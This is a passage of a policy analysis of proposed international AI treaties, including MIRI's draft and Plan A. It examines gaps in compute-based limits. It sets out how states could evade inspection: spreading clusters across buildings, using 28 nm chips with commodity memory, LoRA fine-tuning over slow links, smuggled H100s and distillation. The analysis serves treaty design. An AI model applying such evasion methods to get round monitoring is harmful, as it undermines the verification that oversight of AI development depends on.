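| Chips | 16 | 4,304 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 15,840 trillion | 15,840 trillion |
| Memory | 1.3 terabytes | 138 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 54,000 GB/s | 441,000 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 streams, at 17–20 tokens/s | 32 | 538 |
| Price | $0.7 million | $7.5 million |
| Power of the chips or cards | 11 kilowatts | 176 kilowatts |

The older chips cost about ten times as much and serve 17 times as many streams. This result depends partly on the HTX-301's rated speed, which is untested. It also depends on the limit, because H100s run mixture-of-experts models cheaply only in large clusters, which the draft would allow only in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, the H100 loses most of its advantage, but the HTX-301 is unaffected.

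A state that wanted 10,000 streams would need 5,000 servers, which it could spread over 19 buildings while keeping each one within the limit. The draft forbids owners to split up a cluster to avoid monitoring, so inspectors could object if they found the buildings. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 H100s are probably easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Each of the 19 buildings would use as much power as about 250 H100s, which puts it in the uncertain range.

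The United States has already had this problem with Nvidia's H20, which has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* puts it 20% ahead of the banned H100 at inference. Three Chinese firms ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, while sales were still legal. National caps on chip imports, announced in January 2025 and since withdrawn, used the same arithmetic score and did not count the H20 at all, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The government later required a licence for the H20.

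MIRI's limits have a gap for training too. By Scher and colleagues' own estimate, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that speed, an unmonitored cluster could reach 10²³ FLOP, the threshold at which further training of existing models is banned, in 73 days. The HTX-301 servers would take about five months, if they can train at all.

Other parts of the draft would cover the 28 nm chips. It defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or finer, and AI chips as those advanced chips designed mainly for AI, including inference. Inspectors would monitor any factory that makes AI chips, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. As written, these rules would prevent a state from secretly making thousands of HTX-301s. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips.

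In practice, inspectors would have to know where to look. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory, advanced logic and EUV machines, but a 28 nm chip with commodity DRAM needs none of these. A state could also move to a 40 nm or 55 nm process, which falls outside the definition. The chips would be larger and less efficient, but an older process slows text generation much less than slow memory does.

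### The case for limiting only training

Supporters of a training limit can answer that they aren't trying to restrict ordinary military AI. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they fear could cause human extinction, while preserving the use of current models. A translation tool or a drone's image detector does not bring superintelligence closer. The researchers also suggest excluding "obviously-safe" systems such as image recognition from their definition of AI, though image recognition guides many drones to their targets.

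In the discussion of Plan A that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter called for a much stricter rule, a ban on all new models. The commenter would still let people keep using widely deployed models, because those probably could not cause a loss of human control.

Training is also easier to check. It needs many chips working together for weeks, whereas an inspector could judge whether inference was dangerous only by knowing what the model was doing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would need "more invasive measures". To make the agreement easier to sign, they accept lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors.

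An armed force could therefore run existing models on H100s in a declared facility without breaking the agreement. It would need older chips only if it could not obtain modern ones or refused to let inspectors near its work. So the 28 nm gap matters less for the United States and China than for states with few modern chips.

The case for limiting only training depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They add that once someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control inference as well as training. Since then, according to Astral Codex Ten, the US government has temporarily banned Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. If training were frozen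 later, the models already in circulation would be more dangerous, which would weaken the case for ignoring inference.

### Would rivals sign, and would they cheat?

States care about relative power as well as extinction. A training limit could preserve one side's lead in closed models, so the other side might refuse to sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, doubts that China would accept such an intrusive agreement to close a lead of about eight months. American officials might object that a deal could shrink their lead. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in computing and give it American algorithms, leaving it better placed if the agreement collapsed.

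Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a shared danger does not settle questions of relative power, such as who may inspect sites linked to the military. The scenario's own writers individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and they estimate a 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

Countries may be more willing to sign a treaty that lets them keep using existing models. Under MIRI's draft, members keep their AI chips and non-members lose access to new ones, so a country whose armed forces depend on AI has a reason to join. A ban on military inference would remove that reason. China would probably have to give up a lot under such a ban, since McFaul and Bresnick's procurement records show its armed forces already seeking AI for purposes from translation to command systems.

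Cheating is a separate problem, because a government that wants more than existing models offer could still gain from secret training. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of success, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader replied on the group's blog that China could gain even if its secret project failed, since the agreement would meanwhile slow the United States. Supporters of a stricter plan hope that governments afraid of AI would keep their word, but a government can fear AI and still want a slightly better model than its rival's.

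Older chips weaken the threat of expulsion. MIRI's draft treaty would deny AI chips to non-members and require authorisation for members to sell them other chips made at 28 nm or finer. An expelled state with its own 28 nm factory, enough memory and a copy of the weights could keep 10,000 streams of DeepSeek-R1 running for $140 million. It would lose modern electronics and most of its ability to train AI models, but keep its AI staff assistants and some of its cyber agents.

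Hidden modern chips would be far more useful to a treaty violator than 28 nm chips. Participants in the Plan A discussion considered a secret project with 100,000 graphics chips. If those were H100s in efficient clusters, they could generate 13.7 million streams of text at 20 tokens per second each. The same output from HTX-301 servers would cost about $190 billion. Inspectors with limited time should therefore look for missing H100s before they visit 28 nm factories.

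### Limits on memory

Negotiators could close part of the gap by limiting memory as well as arithmetic. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists memory, operations per second and the connections between devices as quantities that inspectors could measure. The table shows how many HTX-301 servers would fit under three limits, each set at the level of 16 H100s.

| Limit based on | Level | HTX-301 servers | DeepSeek-R1 streams |
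|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 15,840 trillion operations/s | 269 | 538 |
| Memory bandwidth | 53,600 GB/s | 32 | 64 |
| Memory capacity | 1,280 GB | 2 | 4 |

A bandwidth limit would cut the number of fast streams by almost nine tenths. But ordinary computers have memory too, so a rule that counted all memory would require inspections of schools and small companies. About 525 office PCs, each with two DDR5 modules, have as much total bandwidth as 16 H100s, and 80 PCs, each with 16 gigabytes, have as much memory capacity.

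Negotiators could avoid this by counting only memory attached to chips with circuits for multiplying matrices, but many new laptops and phones have those circuits too. They might also exempt devices below a certain bandwidth per chip, but a single HTX-301 has no more bandwidth than an office PC, so it would be exempt too.

US export policy already includes a bandwidth test. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 for arithmetic and have less than 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers must also have an outside laboratory confirm their chips' performance. The test suits large, expensive chips that a company wants to export legally, but a government that makes small chips for its own army has no reason to send them to a laboratory.

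### Inspecting all chips and factories

Inspectors could count every AI chip, whatever its speed, starting at the factories. For modern chips this looks affordable. In a summary of a podcast episode about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

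Even modern chips are hard to count once they have left the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would help find these chips, which it does not do for American investigators now, but its help would be of little use if the government itself were hiding them.

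Inspecting older factories would be a larger task. One plant could make the chips for 10,000 streams in about six hours, so inspectors could not detect this by counting wafers. Checking the masks, the patterned plates used to print a design onto silicon, would work better because each new chip design needs its own set. But inspectors would then need access to the designs of car, phone and military chips in every plant, and companies would object that this exposed their trade secrets.

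The MIRI draft would also restrict trade in many ordinary electronic products, because members could not freely sell non-members any chip made at 28 nm or finer. This would put strong pressure on states to join, but chipmakers would lose customers, and states outside the agreement would have a reason to build their own chip factories.

Some critics of Plan A would stop chip production altogether. Forethought proposes banning new AI computing and new chip factories, because under Plan A total computing would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, a race to superintelligence would be much faster than one today. Forethought admits that under the ban, developers would have to improve models through software, which is harder to make safe and easier for secret projects to copy.

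A commenter in the Plan A discussion suggested going further by dismantling the most advanced factories along with the EUV machines, which they thought would take 10–20 years to rebuild. That plan would make older chips more valuable, because 28 nm plants would then be among the best sources of new AI hardware. Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* cites some analysts who say Chinese companies are close to dominating mature-node production. An American government might hesitate to close advanced plants, where its allies lead, while mature-node plants, where China leads, stay open.

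### Protecting weights

Better security would stop a state from adding stolen models to the ones it can download. Plan A would keep weights in data centres where guards search people for storage devices and outside connections are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades. Today's data centres fall far short of this standard. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found that models could be stolen from the leading data centres, and probably from those under construction too.

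Nobody can guard or recall weights that are already public, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would at least stop better ones from appearing after 2030. Much of the burden would fall on ordinary users and researchers, who would depend on a company or government for access to newer models. One of the plan's authors, replying to the critique of Plan A, thought the plan would still work without this ban.

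Distillation also gets around physical security because it uses a model's answers instead of its weights. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in tighter rules, names large-scale distillation as one reason Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones. A company that sells answers to millions of people can block suspicious accounts, but it cannot stop every customer from training a model on those answers.

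Plan A would require companies to publish their training methods so that many laboratories could compete, but this could also help owners of older models. A commenter on the plan objected that people could use new methods to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. MIRI's draft would instead restrict such research, which would limit what scientists may study and publish.

### Telling training from inference

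Inspectors could try to allow inference while blocking training. Scher and colleagues explain that with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow network cables could limit a cluster to running models. The draft would let inspectors restrict these links, as well as the chips' speed and number formats.

The method is much better at detecting full fine-tuning than LoRA. Suppose eight servers share the training of a 70-billion-parameter model over links of 25 gigabits per second, the speed that MIRI's draft uses to decide whether machines form a cluster. In full fine-tuning, each server exchanges 245 gigabytes at every step, which takes 78 seconds. With rank-16 LoRA adapters, the exchange takes about a fifth of a second. Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect, because the model generates its attempts at each task through ordinary inference.

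Slow links also make legitimate inference more expensive. DeepSeek spreads its model's experts over 144 chips to serve users cheaply, and those chips must exchange data for every token. Slowing the links enough to prevent training would remove much of that efficiency. It would also reduce the advantage of modern clusters over small groups of older chips, which do not depend on such fast links.

A treaty that restricted particular kinds of inference would require inspectors to see the model's inputs and outputs. A critic of Plan A objects that equipment attached to data-centre cables would give governments access to almost everything people do with AI. Plan A includes promises not to keep the data, but the critic doubts that governments would honour them. Armed forces would object to this access even more strongly, since their prompts could contain war plans and the names of agents.

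### Rules on uses

An agreement could ban a harmful use directly, whatever chip or model is involved. Scher and colleagues cite a protocol that bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause unnecessary or indiscriminate suffering.

A group of government experts has met in Geneva under the same convention since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. Its task is to work out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance what legal form that agreement would take. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules on these weapons.

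Rules on use would cover drones, which no limit in MIRI's draft or Plan A comes close to restricting. A small guidance computer has a tiny fraction of an H100's speed, and a chip decades behind the leading edge may be enough for it. But such rules are hard to verify. A drone that waits for an operator to mark a target can carry the same camera and computer as one that chooses its own, and a software update can turn one into the other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces severe political obstacles. Governments would have to rely mainly on wreckage, intelligence and soldiers' testimony, so they would usually learn of a violation after an attack.

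Rules on using AI for cyberattacks and intelligence work would be even harder to check, because such work often leaves no wreckage. The rules could still be useful if they gave victims an agreed basis for sanctions. A rule against AI attacks on hospitals, for example, would not require anyone to inspect the attacker's chips beforehand.

### Accepting what remains

Arms-control agreements have often left out activities that inspectors could not detect. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban allowed underground nuclear tests for that reason. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons, and both kept large arsenals. By the same logic, negotiators could leave existing military AI unrestricted and have inspectors focus on large training runs.

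Under a treaty that limits only training, states would continue to use AI in wars, and some of those uses would kill civilians or help attackers break into poorly defended networks. A state threatened by such attacks might consider the treaty worthless, even if it lowered the risk of extinction. That state would need other protection, such as air defences, better-maintained software or a promise of help from allies.

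What such a treaty leaves out would also grow if research continued. LawAI, in comments on a California policy report, warns that distillation and inference scaling may make models below a compute threshold important enough to regulate, so governments must keep updating the thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 0.6 after three years to restrict training as tightly as before. Ten HTX-301 servers would together fit under the lower limit and could serve 20 streams of DeepSeek-R1. Their cards would use less than 7 kilowatts, far too little for an inspector to detect.
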